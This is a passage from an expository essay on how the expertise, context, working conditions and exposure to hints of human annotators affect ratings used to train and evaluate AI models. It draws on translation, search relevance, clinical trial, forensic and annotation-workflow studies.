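The cleanest comparison comes from translation. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), professional translators and crowdworkers scored the same news translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect meaning and grammar). Most of the translations came from machine systems in the 2020 round of WMT, a yearly translation competition, and a few came from people. Both groups saw each passage beside its source and could scroll through the rest of the document.

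| English to German | Crowdworkers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Second human translation | 5.20 | 4.90 |
| Human paraphrase | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Weakest machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 |

Crowdworkers rated the best human translation 0.20 points above the best machine translation, while professionals rated it 1.21 points above. The two groups gave the human translation nearly the same score, but professionals scored the machine translation more than a point lower than crowdworkers did. Because crowdworkers were lenient mainly toward machine translation, their ratings distorted the comparison.

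Professionals and crowdworkers also disagreed about the paraphrase, which linguists produced by rewording an existing translation as much as they could. Professionals ranked it above every machine system, while crowdworkers ranked it below two of them. Freitag and colleagues think that crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the source. For Chinese-to-English translation, crowdworkers ranked a machine system first and the two human translations second and seventh, while professionals ranked the human translations in the top two places.

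Professionals supplied three ratings per passage and crowdworkers only one. That makes the crowd's score for any single passage noisier, but it shouldn't bias an average over 1,418 passages. A more serious alternative explanation is that the crowdworkers were careless rather than ignorant. If five out of six crowd ratings had nothing to do with the translation, a true gap of 1.21 points would shrink to 0.20, which is the gap the crowd produced. Such ratings wouldn't move the paraphrase below a machine system, but the paraphrase trailed the best system by only 0.07 points, which could be chance.

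Six professionals rated about 7,000 passages each, while the 276 crowdworkers averaged about 51, so the professionals also got far more practice at rating. The experiment shows convincingly that their ratings separated human from machine translation far better than the crowdworkers' did, but we can't tell how much of that difference came from knowing how to translate.

### What marking each error added

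Freitag and colleagues also asked six other professionals to mark errors instead of giving an overall score. These raters highlighted each error and chose its category and severity. A minor error usually added one penalty point and a major one five, while a passage too garbled to analyse received 25. The best human translation averaged 0.75 penalty points and the best machine translation 2.02.

For English to German, the error-marking method ranked the ten translations in the same order as the professionals' 0-to-6 scores, except that two neighbouring machine systems swapped places. Replacing crowdworkers with professionals had changed the ranking much more than replacing the scale with this stricter procedure did. That suggests the raters mattered more than the standard, at least for ranking whole systems. But crowdworkers never tried the error-marking method, and it might have helped them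 more than it helped the professionals, who were already looking for errors.

The method mattered more for individual passages. The two sets of professional ratings had a correlation of only about 0.5 at that level, and training data consist of individual judgements, not system averages. A developer could also learn from the marks which kinds of error to fix, but not from a score of 4 out of 6 alone. Machine systems, for example, collected more than four times as many points as human translators for mistranslation, but fewer than half as many for adding material that wasn't in the source.

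### Skill and context in the claim of human parity

In 2018, Microsoft researchers reported that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did, based on bilingual crowdworkers' scores for single sentences. Those crowdworkers lacked both expertise and context. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) tested the effects of expertise and context separately in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*.

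To test the effect of skill, the study had two professional translators and three language-technology researchers rank a human translation, the Microsoft system's output and a Google Translate version. The researchers were native Chinese speakers working in an English-speaking country, so they were very different from typical crowdworkers. Everyone saw one sentence at a time, with the source sentences before and after it.

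Läubli and colleagues converted the rankings into scores that rise as a translation wins more often. Professionals put the human translation 1.05 points above the Microsoft system, a significant difference. The researchers put it 0.38 points above, which wasn't significant even though they had supplied more of the comparisons. Both groups placed Google's version far behind. Expertise was most useful when the translations were close in quality, as outputs from good models increasingly are. With only two professionals and three researchers, individual taste could account for some of the difference between the groups.

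Läubli, Sennrich and Volk first described the context experiment in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018). They kept skill constant by using only professional translators, who judged which of two translations better expressed the source, sometimes for isolated sentences and sometimes for whole articles.

| Shown to professional translators | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
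|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Whole documents | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |

Professionals judging single sentences had no significant preference between the human and machine translations, just like the crowdworkers in the original study. They significantly preferred the human translation when they judged whole documents. In one article, the human translator called an app "WeChat Move the Car" every time, while the machine used three different names, including "Twitter Move Car". Any one of these might pass in an isolated sentence, so even a translator with decades of experience couldn't have spotted the inconsistency without seeing more of the article.

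Freitag and colleagues' crowdworkers had context without expertise, a combination nobody in these two experiments had. They could read the whole document, but they still ranked a machine system first for Chinese to English. The comparison is rough because the systems were two or three years newer. Still, raters seem to have needed both context and expertise to see the difference, much as only a pharmacist who knew about the lisinopril could properly judge the answer about ibuprofen.

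The scores are out of date, since they describe systems from 2017 and 2020. Models also do much of the rating now. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, describes a shift from counting words that match a reference translation to using small models trained to score text, or general language models prompted to act as judges. In Gehrmann's test on difficult pairs of English-to-Chinese translations, a three-year-old scoring model picked the one that people had rated higher 86% of the time, against 80% for the much larger GPT-4o. For Chinese-to-English translations, the scoring model was right only 59% of the time, against 77% for GPT-4o.

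Gehrmann points out that these scoring models do the same job as reward models. Developers still need human ratings to train and check them, so the choice of rater still matters. A model trained on ratings like those of the 2020 crowd would probably learn to favour literal translations and apply that preference to every text it scored.

### Knowing the need or knowing the subject

Research on search engines separates knowing what the person who typed a query is looking for from knowing the subject, while translation studies tend to combine the two. In *Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008), three groups judged whether documents were relevant to the same queries. The first group had written the queries and knew the subject, the second knew the subject but hadn't written the queries, and the third neither wrote the queries nor knew the subject.

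The first two groups shared expertise, so a difference between them should come from knowing the need. A difference between the last two should come from expertise, since both were guessing at someone else's need. The three groups often disagreed about individual documents. To see whether these disagreements mattered, Bailey and colleagues ranked the search systems by each group's judgements. *Assessors Agreement* (Palotti, Zuccon and colleagues, 2016) reports how closely the rankings matched on two measures of search quality, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

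| Judges | Wrote the query | Knew the subject | Match with the query writers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query writers | Yes | Yes | 1 by definition |
| Other experts | No | Yes | 0.96 and 0.94 |
| Non-experts | No | No | 0.73 and 0.66 |

A tau of 0.96 means that two rankings put about 98% of pairs of systems in the same order, and 0.66 means about 83%. Experts could therefore stand in for the query writers fairly safely, while non-experts changed which systems looked better. This suggests that expertise matters more than knowing the need, but every query writer in the experiment also knew the subject. Someone asking a chatbot for help usually knows the need but not the subject, like the 74-year-old with the blood pressure tablets, who may know nothing about drug interactions.

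Other studies found more benefit from knowing what the searcher wanted. *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments* (Sakai, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2013 experiment at Google in which people chose the better page of results more reliably for their own queries than for other people's. A 2008 study improved non-experts' labels by giving them experts' written statements of what the searcher intended. Some of the knowledge that judges lack can therefore be written down. But according to *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025), modern test sets often omit the description of the query, which leaves each judge to interpret the query freely.

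In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Microsoft researchers Thomas and Craswell (2023) collected careful feedback from real searchers, used it to choose a language model and prompt that produced matching labels, and then had the model label at scale. The model was as accurate as human labellers, but its accuracy changed unpredictably when the researchers merely paraphrased the prompt, so they still needed searchers' own labels to check it. The method appeals to developers because a small amount of feedback from people who know what they were searching for can guide a large number of labels from a model without that knowledge.

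### The same expertise with less care

If expertise explained most of the advantage, experts should do well even under poor working conditions. Palotti and colleagues ran a rare test of this. Their reference labels for a medical search task came from medical students paid 20 euros an hour. They then collected labels for the same documents from unpaid medical students, who worked in a class under time pressure and without training, and from unpaid laypeople in research laboratories, who received training and had no time limit.

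| Compared with paid medical students | Top ten results | Average precision | Rank-biased precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid medical students | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Unpaid laypeople | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Random labels | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

The columns show Kendall's tau for three ways of scoring a search system. The unpaid students matched their paid colleagues better than laypeople did on one measure, worse on another and equally well on the third. When systems were scored by average precision, the students' labels were barely better than random ones. The students were asked whether a document supported the correct diagnosis, but they tended to judge whether it matched the words of the query. They had much the same medical education as the paid group and saw the same information on the screen, but used it differently.

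This comparison can't separate the effects of pay from those of training or time pressure, and its results depend on assuming that the paid students were correct. But it is some evidence against the view that expertise explains the whole gap between professionals and crowdworkers. In the translation study, the experts also had better working conditions.

Sakai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They wrote the queries for a new web search test and judged the results themselves, and two outside groups judged the same 10,333 pairs of queries and documents. The outside judges' motivation or training seemed to matter more than whether a judge had written the query. Sakai and colleagues then rechecked documents that they had rejected and outside judges had accepted, and changed their minds about nearly half. Knowing that others had found these documents relevant may have swayed them,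 but some of the rejections were plain oversights, so people can miss relevant documents in a long list even when they know exactly what they want.

Working conditions also affect crowd labels. In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) found that relevance labels changed with the time of day, the day of the week, fatigue and the items a worker had just seen. An expert who works short sessions for good pay avoids some of these effects because of the working conditions, not because of expertise.

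### Graduate degrees and chatbot answers

MultiPref is a preference dataset of 10,461 comparisons between chatbot responses. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each comparison. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the experts had a graduate degree in the relevant field. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked at the 2,885 comparisons in which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The crowdworkers and experts reached different verdicts on 23.6% of these, counting a tie as a verdict, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

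The 9.2% may not be an effect of expertise, because annotators of the same kind also disagree. Suppose every annotator, expert or not, has an 82% chance of choosing the response that most people would prefer. Two pairs that are each unanimous would then choose opposite winners about 9% of the time. Jha doesn't compare two pairs of crowdworkers or two pairs of experts. Without that baseline, the figure shows how much labels depend on who happens to supply them, but not how much of the difference comes from having a degree.

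Better evidence that the groups differ systematically comes from three language models that judged the same responses. They agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Jha suggests that the models may have learned crowdworkers' tastes from their training data, but couldn't test this. Another possible explanation is that the crowd's labels were easier to predict. The dataset doesn't show which group was right.

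The experts didn't agree much with each other either, and gave different verdicts on half of the comparisons. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that on about 39% of the dataset's comparisons, annotators disagreed about the winner and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. That much disagreement would be worrying on a question with a right answer, but there is no reason to expect two people to agree about tone or length because they both have graduate degrees.

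This disagreement did not change the ranking of the six models that MultiPref compares, but Jha shows that it could change a ranking of more closely matched models. Changing the group of annotators moved a model's win rate by about two points, and with ten models spread over the same range, there would be an 86% chance that at least one changed rank. Errors that cancel out in a ranking can still affect a reward model, because it learns from the individual comparisons.

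Experts also need to know what to look for, even when they are very well paid. *Multimodal RewardBench*, a 2025 test of reward models that handle images and text, offered its expert annotators $250 an hour. All three experts agreed on whether a response was correct only 61% of the time. After the researchers told them to focus on major errors and omissions, the figure rose to 75%, although higher agreement doesn't prove that the later answers were more accurate.

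### Psychiatrists who disagreed

The strongest challenge to relying on experts comes from mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses for safety and quality. The psychiatrists had a detailed scoring guide, practised together for 90 minutes, and didn't know which model had written each response.

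The raters' agreement was poor on all eight qualities. Jafari and colleagues estimate that only about 27% of the variation in the ratings reflected real differences between responses, and that the rest came from the raters and measurement error. The raters disagreed more about responses on suicide and self-harm than about those on attention-deficit disorder.

That statistic overstates how much the psychiatrists disagreed. It compares their disagreement with the differences between responses, so if most of the responses were about equally good, even small disagreements would look large. On a five-point scale, a rating was on average about half a point from the mean of the three. The disagreements weren't random, though.

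The psychiatrists rated how clearly each chatbot stated its limits. One scored 332 of the 360 responses a 2 and averaged 2.1, while another averaged 3.8. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said that a high score required the chatbot to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the chatbot didn't pose as a therapist and suggested professional help. Averaging their ratings gives a score that neither psychiatrist would defend, and hiring more psychiatrists would only change the mix of opinions being averaged.

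Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement can't resolve such disagreement, because the psychiatrists hold different views of good care. That is probably the cause, but the conclusion goes too far. A developer can decide whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI, and psychiatrists can then check whether it said so, though they may still think the rule is wrong. In Coyne's terms, their disagreement is valuable evidence until the designers have chosen a rule, after which it is a nuisance.

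In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six other clinicians worked with such a rule. They rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users at various levels of suicide risk, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Their form divided the judgement into 30 specific items. On the question that had divided the psychiatrists, the rule was that a chatbot's failure to disclose that it is an AI is less than ideal but unlikely to cause harm.

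Both studies measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.77 among Bentley and colleagues' clinicians and 0.15 among the psychiatrists. Suicide risk was one of the subjects on which the psychiatrists disagreed most, so an easier topic doesn't explain the difference.

The detailed form is a likely explanation, but not the only one. The six clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and they received feedback after every 30 conversations. They also read whole conversations, while the psychiatrists saw single replies. Clinicians who have the same employer and use the same form may also make the same mistakes. The six still disagreed at times, most often with one clinician calling a chatbot's behaviour best practice and another calling it potentially very harmful.

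Specific criteria may let people without clinical training do some of this work. Psychologists and psychiatrists helped write the criteria used in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) to judge chatbot replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. The raters agreed substantially with one another, and the paper leaves using domain experts as raters to future work. Clinicians would still have to check whether the raters had agreed on the right answers.

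### Whether practice builds competence

If annotators learned the subject as they worked, a developer could train experts instead of hiring them. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) followed 25 people as they labelled AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to influence an adolescent. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the other 15 were adolescents, parents and teachers. Each person looked for 20 influence techniques, such as flattery, and described their likely consequences. They labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, and then the original 30 again.

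Everyone felt more competent by the end, and the average time per dialogue fell from 6.6 to 5.9 minutes. The labels improved less clearly. The average number of consequences experts listed per dialogue rose from 2.3 to 3.3 the second time, while non-experts stayed at about 2.5. Agreement about techniques, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose slightly among experts, from 0.38 to 0.41, and stayed at 0.29 among non-experts. Practice seems to have helped people who already had a framework for interpreting the dialogues, though a longer list of consequences isn't necessarily better.

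Markiewicz and colleagues also used each set of labels to teach language models the task. Labels from the second round worked slightly better. With 30 examples, one model's score rose from 0.521 to 0.536, where 1 is a perfect match with the annotators' labels.

Even that small gain may not come from competence. The researchers tested the models on 800 of the dialogues that the same annotators had labelled between the first and second sets, so a model could score higher by copying their settled habits, including their mistakes. The annotators also attended a session to clear up misunderstandings after they produced the first set of labels but before they produced the test labels and the second set. A group that attended the session but labelled nothing in between would show how much the practice itself contributed.

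## What knowing more does to independent judgement

Annotators who learn more about an item may also learn which answer somebody wants, or which answer a colleague or an AI has already given. If this knowledge sways them, their labels no longer count as separate evidence. Few annotation studies have measured this effect. Researchers in medicine and forensic science have studied it for decades, because someone can lose their health or liberty when a hint sways a doctor or a fingerprint examiner.

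### Assessors who know who got the treatment

In a randomised clinical trial, some patients get a new treatment and others get a placebo or the usual care. An assessor then judges the results, such as whether a wound has healed. Researchers often blind the assessor by hiding who got the treatment. Knowing who was treated adds no information about how a wound looks, but it may lead an assessor who hopes the treatment works to see more healing than there is.

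Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, found 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcome, nearly always in the same patients. For each set of verdicts, they used an odds ratio, which is the odds of failure (failures divided by successes) in the treated group divided by the odds in the untreated group. A lower odds ratio makes the treatment look better. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded assessors' (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so the unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect by 36%.

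The unblinded assessors did this even though they mostly agreed with their blinded colleagues. In the 12 trials with data on agreement, the two groups gave the same verdict on a median of 78% of patients. In the median trial, changing the verdict on just 3% of patients would have removed the bias.

A few changed verdicts can noticeably alter a trial's result. Suppose a trial of a wound treatment has 100 treated and 100 untreated patients, and a blinded assessor counts 40 failures in the first group and 50 in the second. The odds ratio is (40/60) / (50/50), or 0.67. An unblinded assessor, who expects the treatment to work, judges six of those 40 treated patients to be healed but agrees about everyone else. The odds ratio falls to (34/66) / (50/50), or 0.52, which is 23% lower, although the two assessors agree on 97% of patients.

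In the real trials, the unblinded assessors were too optimistic about both groups of patients, counting 18% fewer failures than blinded assessors among the untreated and 35% fewer among the treated. Only the difference between those two figures distorts the comparison between the groups.

### Why a larger study found nothing

Eight years later, a much larger study called MetaBLIND, with Hróbjartsson as its senior author, found no such effect. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) examined 142 meta-analyses, each of which pools trials on one medical question, covering 1,153 trials in total. Its analysis of assessor blinding used 46 meta-analyses with 397 trials, all with outcomes that required some judgement. The average ratio was 1.01 (95% interval 0.86 to 1.18), where 1 means no difference. The ratio didn't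 clearly depend on how subjective the outcome was, and it went from 0.94 for the least subjective outcomes to 1.10 for the most, the opposite of the expected direction.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared two assessors within the same trial, so the patients and the treatment were the same. Moustgaard and colleagues compared trials with blinded assessors to trials without them, and those trials could differ in many other ways. For example, in trials with blinded assessors, upcoming treatment assignments were also more likely to have been properly hidden from the staff enrolling patients.

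Adjusting for that difference barely changed the result. Moustgaard and colleagues also note that sloppiness of this kind should make unblinded trials look too favourable, which would exaggerate the effect of blinding rather than hide it. But trials run under ordinary clinical conditions may be less likely to use blinding and may also show smaller benefits, because patients take their medicine less reliably, and this could have hidden the effect. Trial reports are also often vague about who was blinded, and sorting trials into the wrong group pulls the ratio towards 1.

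The comparison within trials also has weaknesses. Few trials use both kinds of assessor, and those that do may be unusual. All 21 trials had possible confounders, such as one assessor examining the wound and the other a photograph. The ratio in individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4.

The two averages are also less far apart than they look, since both intervals include an exaggeration of 4% to 14%. Later reviews mostly find some effect:

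- Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, put the ratio for yes-or-no outcomes at 0.86 when they pooled comparisons within trials and 0.82 when they pooled comparisons between trials, so the choice of design can't be the whole explanation. Their adjusted between-trial figure was 1.04, but it came from a single study with the same 46 meta-analyses and 397 trials as MetaBLIND.
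- Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024), in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, surveyed 41 studies and put the ratio for subjective outcomes at 0.69, which they rated as high-certainty evidence.
- *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* looked at side effects instead of benefits, in 858 trials, and found a ratio of 1.00.

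There is good evidence that knowing the treatment can bias subjective verdicts, but poor evidence about the typical size of the bias. We should expect this if the bias depends on what each assessor hopes for. Some assessors have a stake in the treatment and others don't care, so an average over many trials describes neither group. Hróbjartsson and colleagues warn against using their 36% as a correction factor for this reason, and Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend blinding wherever it is feasible.

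### Reading a scan with the patient's history

A radiologist who knows that a patient fell on an outstretched hand and has pain at the base of the thumb knows where to look for a fracture. This information, unlike a treatment assignment, is relevant to what the image shows.

In 2004, Clement Loy and Les Irwig reviewed 16 studies in which people read diagnostic tests, mostly scans, with and without clinical information. On the whole, readers with the information were more accurate, finding more real abnormalities without raising more false alarms. A 2021 review by Castillo and colleagues also concluded that clinical information tends to make radiologists' reports more accurate.

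Readers given the history found more real fractures without reporting more false ones, which suggests that the history helped them see the fractures. If it had merely made them expect a fracture, they would have reported more false ones too. But the result is an average over cases where the history was mostly informative, and a misleading history could still lead a reader to look at the wrong bone.

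Even accurate information, correctly read, can lead to an error if two people use it in turn, because it may be counted twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient's odds of having a disease start at 1 to 4. The history multiplies the odds by 4, and the scan, judged by itself, multiplies them by 3. A doctor who combines the two gets odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% chance of disease. Now suppose the radiologist has read the history and lets it strengthen the report, so that the report seems to multiply the odds by 12. If the doctor assumes the report reflects only the scan and counts the history again, the odds become 12 to 1, or 92%.

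### Fingerprints and confessions

Double counting can help convict someone in a criminal case. If a fingerprint examiner hears that the suspect has confessed and becomes more inclined to see a match, the jury will treat the confession and the match as two separate pieces of evidence. The confession may well be good evidence of guilt, but it contains no information about the ridges of the print.

The cognitive scientist Itiel Dror tested whether such information changes experts' conclusions in an experiment published in 2006 with David Charlton and Ailsa Péron. They gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged a match in a real case about five years earlier. The examiners didn't recognise their earlier work. A colleague told them that these were the prints the FBI had used to wrongly link an American lawyer, Brandon Mayfield, to the 2004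 Madrid train bombings. They were supposed to ignore this and look only at the prints. Three now said the prints didn't match, one said there wasn't enough information to decide, and one still called them a match.

That result is dramatic, but it comes from five people, and nobody re-examined their old prints without the story, so some of them might have changed their minds anyway. A second experiment by Dror and Charlton in the same year included that check. Six examiners each judged eight pairs of prints from their own past cases. Half the pairs came with new context, such as that the suspect had confessed or had been in police custody at the time of the crime. The examiners changed four of 24 decisions with the context and two of 24 without it. A gap of two decisions could easily be chance. The two changes without new context also show that experts sometimes contradict themselves on identical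 evidence without any prompting.

In 2011, Dror and Greg Hampikian studied the effect of context on DNA analysis. They used a mixed sample from a real rape case, in which the original analysts knew about the case and had concluded that a suspect could not be excluded as a contributor. Of 17 analysts who saw the same data without being told about the case, one agreed with the original conclusion, four found the data inconclusive and 12 excluded the suspect. Context may have swayed the original analysts, but they also worked in a different laboratory, and the 17 disagreed among themselves even without the context.

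These experiments show that context can change experts' conclusions, but they are too small to establish how often it does. They also suggest that a hint is most likely to sway an examiner when a print is ambiguous, because a clear print leaves little to interpret. This is a concern for annotation because developers most need annotators' judgement on ambiguous items.

### Judging first and learning the rest later

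Withholding everything would deprive examiners of information they need. Forensic scientists, including Dan Krane and colleagues in 2008 and later Dror, therefore proposed sequential unmasking, which controls the order in which examiners learn things.

For a fingerprint, the procedure works roughly as follows. The examiner first sees only the print from the crime scene, marks its features, decides whether it is clear enough to compare, and records these judgements with a confidence level for each. The examiner then sees the suspect's print. The order matters because someone who has already seen the suspect's print may find its features in a smudge. The examiner compares the two prints and records a conclusion. The comparison may lead the examiner to revise the earlier marks, but the record keeps the original marks, the changes and the reasons for them. Relevant background, such as the surface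 the print came from, can be available whenever the examiner needs it. A confession is withheld at least until the conclusion is recorded, and there is usually no reason to reveal it at all.

Examiners can still change their minds under this procedure, but other people can see what an examiner thought before receiving a given piece of information, so they can judge whether the change was an improvement.

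### Checking an AI's suggestion

Annotators increasingly check labels suggested by an AI instead of labelling from scratch, because this saves developers time. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied this practice with 2,784 online participants. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, with a message such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI. Is this correct?" The researchers had actually written the suggestions themselves so that they could control the errors.

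Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. The others only had to mark it. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions, as we would expect of people avoiding extra work. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), though accuracy didn't differ in a model that adjusted for other factors. The extra effort therefore made people more likely to accept the AI's answer without making them less accurate overall.

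A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. It also didn't matter whether the AI's first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, so people don't seem to have formed a lasting opinion of the AI early on.

Participants' attitudes mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with a less favourable view caught more of the wrong suggestions and also rejected more of the correct ones, but they were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues conclude that scepticism helps people check AI output.

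That conclusion depends on how often the AI is wrong. Four of the seven scored tables had wrong suggestions, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored 57%. As an invented example, suppose a sceptic catches 80% of wrong suggestions but also rejects 30% of correct ones, while a more trusting person catches 60% and rejects 20%. At the study's error rate, the sceptic scores 76% and the trusting person 69%. If only one suggestion in ten is wrong, the sceptic scores 71% and the trusting person 78%. A developer with a fairly accurate model therefore shouldn't simply recruit people who dislike AI. Attitudes weren't randomised either, so sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways.

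Incomplete knowledge of the rules limited all participants. They corrected 82% of misspelt numbers but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the definitions they had been given. All participants saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how they would have answered without any.

What people hear about a model can also change how they correct it. In *Human-in-the-Loop Annotation for Image-Based Engagement Estimation*, Subramanya, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) told 29 people that a model which scored how engaged someone looked had performed poorly in the past. They adjusted its scores more than before, although the model hadn't changed. But they had just worked through a round of deliberately distorted scores, which may by itself have made them suspicious.

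### Explanations that carry an answer

An AI can influence annotators without stating a label. In *Closing the Loop*, Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues (2023) asked 11 volunteers to decide whether each of 200 Instagram posts was sponsored. Some volunteers saw only the caption. Others also saw a short explanation by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which listed key words and gave reasons, such as that a discount code indicated a partnership. The explanations didn't include the model's label, but it was usually easy to guess.

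Annotators who saw explanations agreed more with the model and with each other. They all gave the same label to about 54.5% of posts, compared with 46.5% for annotators who saw no explanations.

| Annotators | Majority matched GPT, without explanations | Majority matched GPT, with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Legal experts (two different people in each column) | 77.5% | 92.0% |
| Non-experts | 81.0% | 88.5% |
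| The four who labelled the posts both ways | 78.5% | 87.0% |

The legal experts, who knew the rules on social media advertising, moved the most. Agreement between the two of them also rose, from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.52 to 0.62. But each condition had only two people, so the difference could come from the people rather than the conditions. The last row is better evidence, because the same four non-experts moved towards the model. The share of posts they called sponsored hardly changed, from 53.1% to 54.5%, so they weren't just calling more posts sponsored, but changing their answers in both directions towards the model's labels.

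Whether their labels got better is unknown, because the study had reference answers only for posts with an open disclosure such as "#ad". On those, the four went from 96.9% to 100%. The percentages fit a set of 32 posts, so the gain would be a single post. The model had been fairly good at spotting undisclosed advertising in an earlier test, so following it may have helped.

Bertaglia and colleagues had instructed the model to favour "sponsored" when it was uncertain, so that it would catch more hidden advertising. In the full groups, the share of posts that annotators called sponsored rose from 54.6% to 59.8%. The groups contained different people, so the instruction may not be the cause, but it could easily have influenced the annotators through the model's explanations. That possibility should worry anyone who uses such explanations, because a developer who later checked the model against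 those labels could be checking it partly against their own instruction.

### Facts about the item and hints about the answer

These studies suggest that information bearing on the right answer, such as the patient's sore thumb, can make a judgement more accurate. Information about which answer someone hopes for or has already given, such as the treatment assignment, the confession or the AI's implied verdict, mainly makes the judgement resemble someone else's, so annotators' errors become more correlated.

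The distinction between facts about an item and other opinions of it isn't perfectly sharp. A competent colleague's verdict is evidence about the right answer, and so is an accurate model's. An annotator whose answer was final and would never be combined with another would be right to consider both. The harm comes when the developer counts the colleague's opinion, the model's opinion and the annotator's label as three independent opinions. What counts as a fact about the item also depends on the annotator's role. Annotators who stand in for the designers need to see the designers' rule, but not how the designers judged that item.

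In the earlier example about taking ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets, response A calls the drug fine for a few days and response B suggests asking a pharmacist. A developer could sort the available information like this.

| Information | When the annotator sees it |
|---|---|
| The user's earlier messages, which mention being 74 and taking lisinopril and a water tablet | From the start |
| The rule about raising serious risks | From the start |
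| A reference work on drug interactions | From the start |
| The AI judge's choice and its reasons | After recording an answer |
| Other annotators' answers | After recording an answer |
| Which model wrote each response, and which one the developer hopes will win | Never |

Deciding when to tell annotators the product's purpose is harder, because knowing that the assistant will serve a pharmacy may make them more cautious. A developer that wants to know which response is medically correct can ask before mentioning the pharmacy, but annotators need to know about the pharmacy from the start if they are asked how cautious its assistant should be.

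Suppose an annotator reads the messages, overlooks the interaction, and records A with low confidence. The screen then shows that the AI judge chose B because ibuprofen with those two drugs can injure the kidneys. The annotator looks this up, switches to B, and cites the reference as the reason. Another annotator switches to B and writes only that the AI is probably right. The developer keeps each person's answers from before and after the reveal. It can reasonably train on the first annotator's revised answer, which rests on a fact that anyone can check. The second annotator's switch adds no information beyond the AI's own vote. To measure agreement between annotators, or to test the AI judge against people, the developer should use only the first answers.

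Applying sequential unmasking to annotation in this way is an inference from medicine and forensic science, and it might not hold. Trial staff may have spent years on a treatment, while a crowdworker has no obvious reason to care which chatbot wins. But crowdworkers' pay depends on the requester's approval, which gives them a reason to guess the answer the requester wants. Committing to an answer early might also make people defend it, even when the AI has found a real mistake.

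A more practical objection is the time the full procedure takes. An examiner may spend hours on one print, but an annotator spends only a minute or two on a pair of responses, so most developers could use the full procedure only for a sample of items. Hiding which model wrote a response takes almost no extra work and could be done for all of them. Beck and colleagues' participants made fewer corrections when a correction meant more typing, so requiring a reason only from annotators who change their answer would discourage changes. The form should also require a reason from those who keep their answer.

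## What AI developers' own records show about quality, price and volume

Several developers have described how they chose, instructed and paid the annotators behind real models, though they have rarely published anything as careful as sequential unmasking. They usually changed several things at once, so their accounts are more useful for learning what went wrong than why.

### OpenAI trains its annotators

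An early OpenAI project produced summaries that its annotators liked and its researchers didn't. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), annotators picked the best of four texts, so chance agreement was 25%. On summaries of Reddit posts, annotators agreed with the researchers 38% of the time and with each other 46% of the time. Researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). The gap between 38% and 46% could be chance, or it could mean the annotators shared an idea of a good summary that the researchers rejected. The annotators tended to prefer summaries that copied sentences from the post.

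*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI changed its approach. The researchers compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements before writing instructions. New annotators went through paid training in which they sometimes learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It paid them by the hour rather than per comparison, and discussed hard cases with them in a chat room and on video calls.

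Annotators also wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the original post. People who have read the post may not notice that a summary is ambiguous, and the summary's eventual readers won't have the post. Like sequential unmasking, this step records annotators' judgement before they see information that would bias it.

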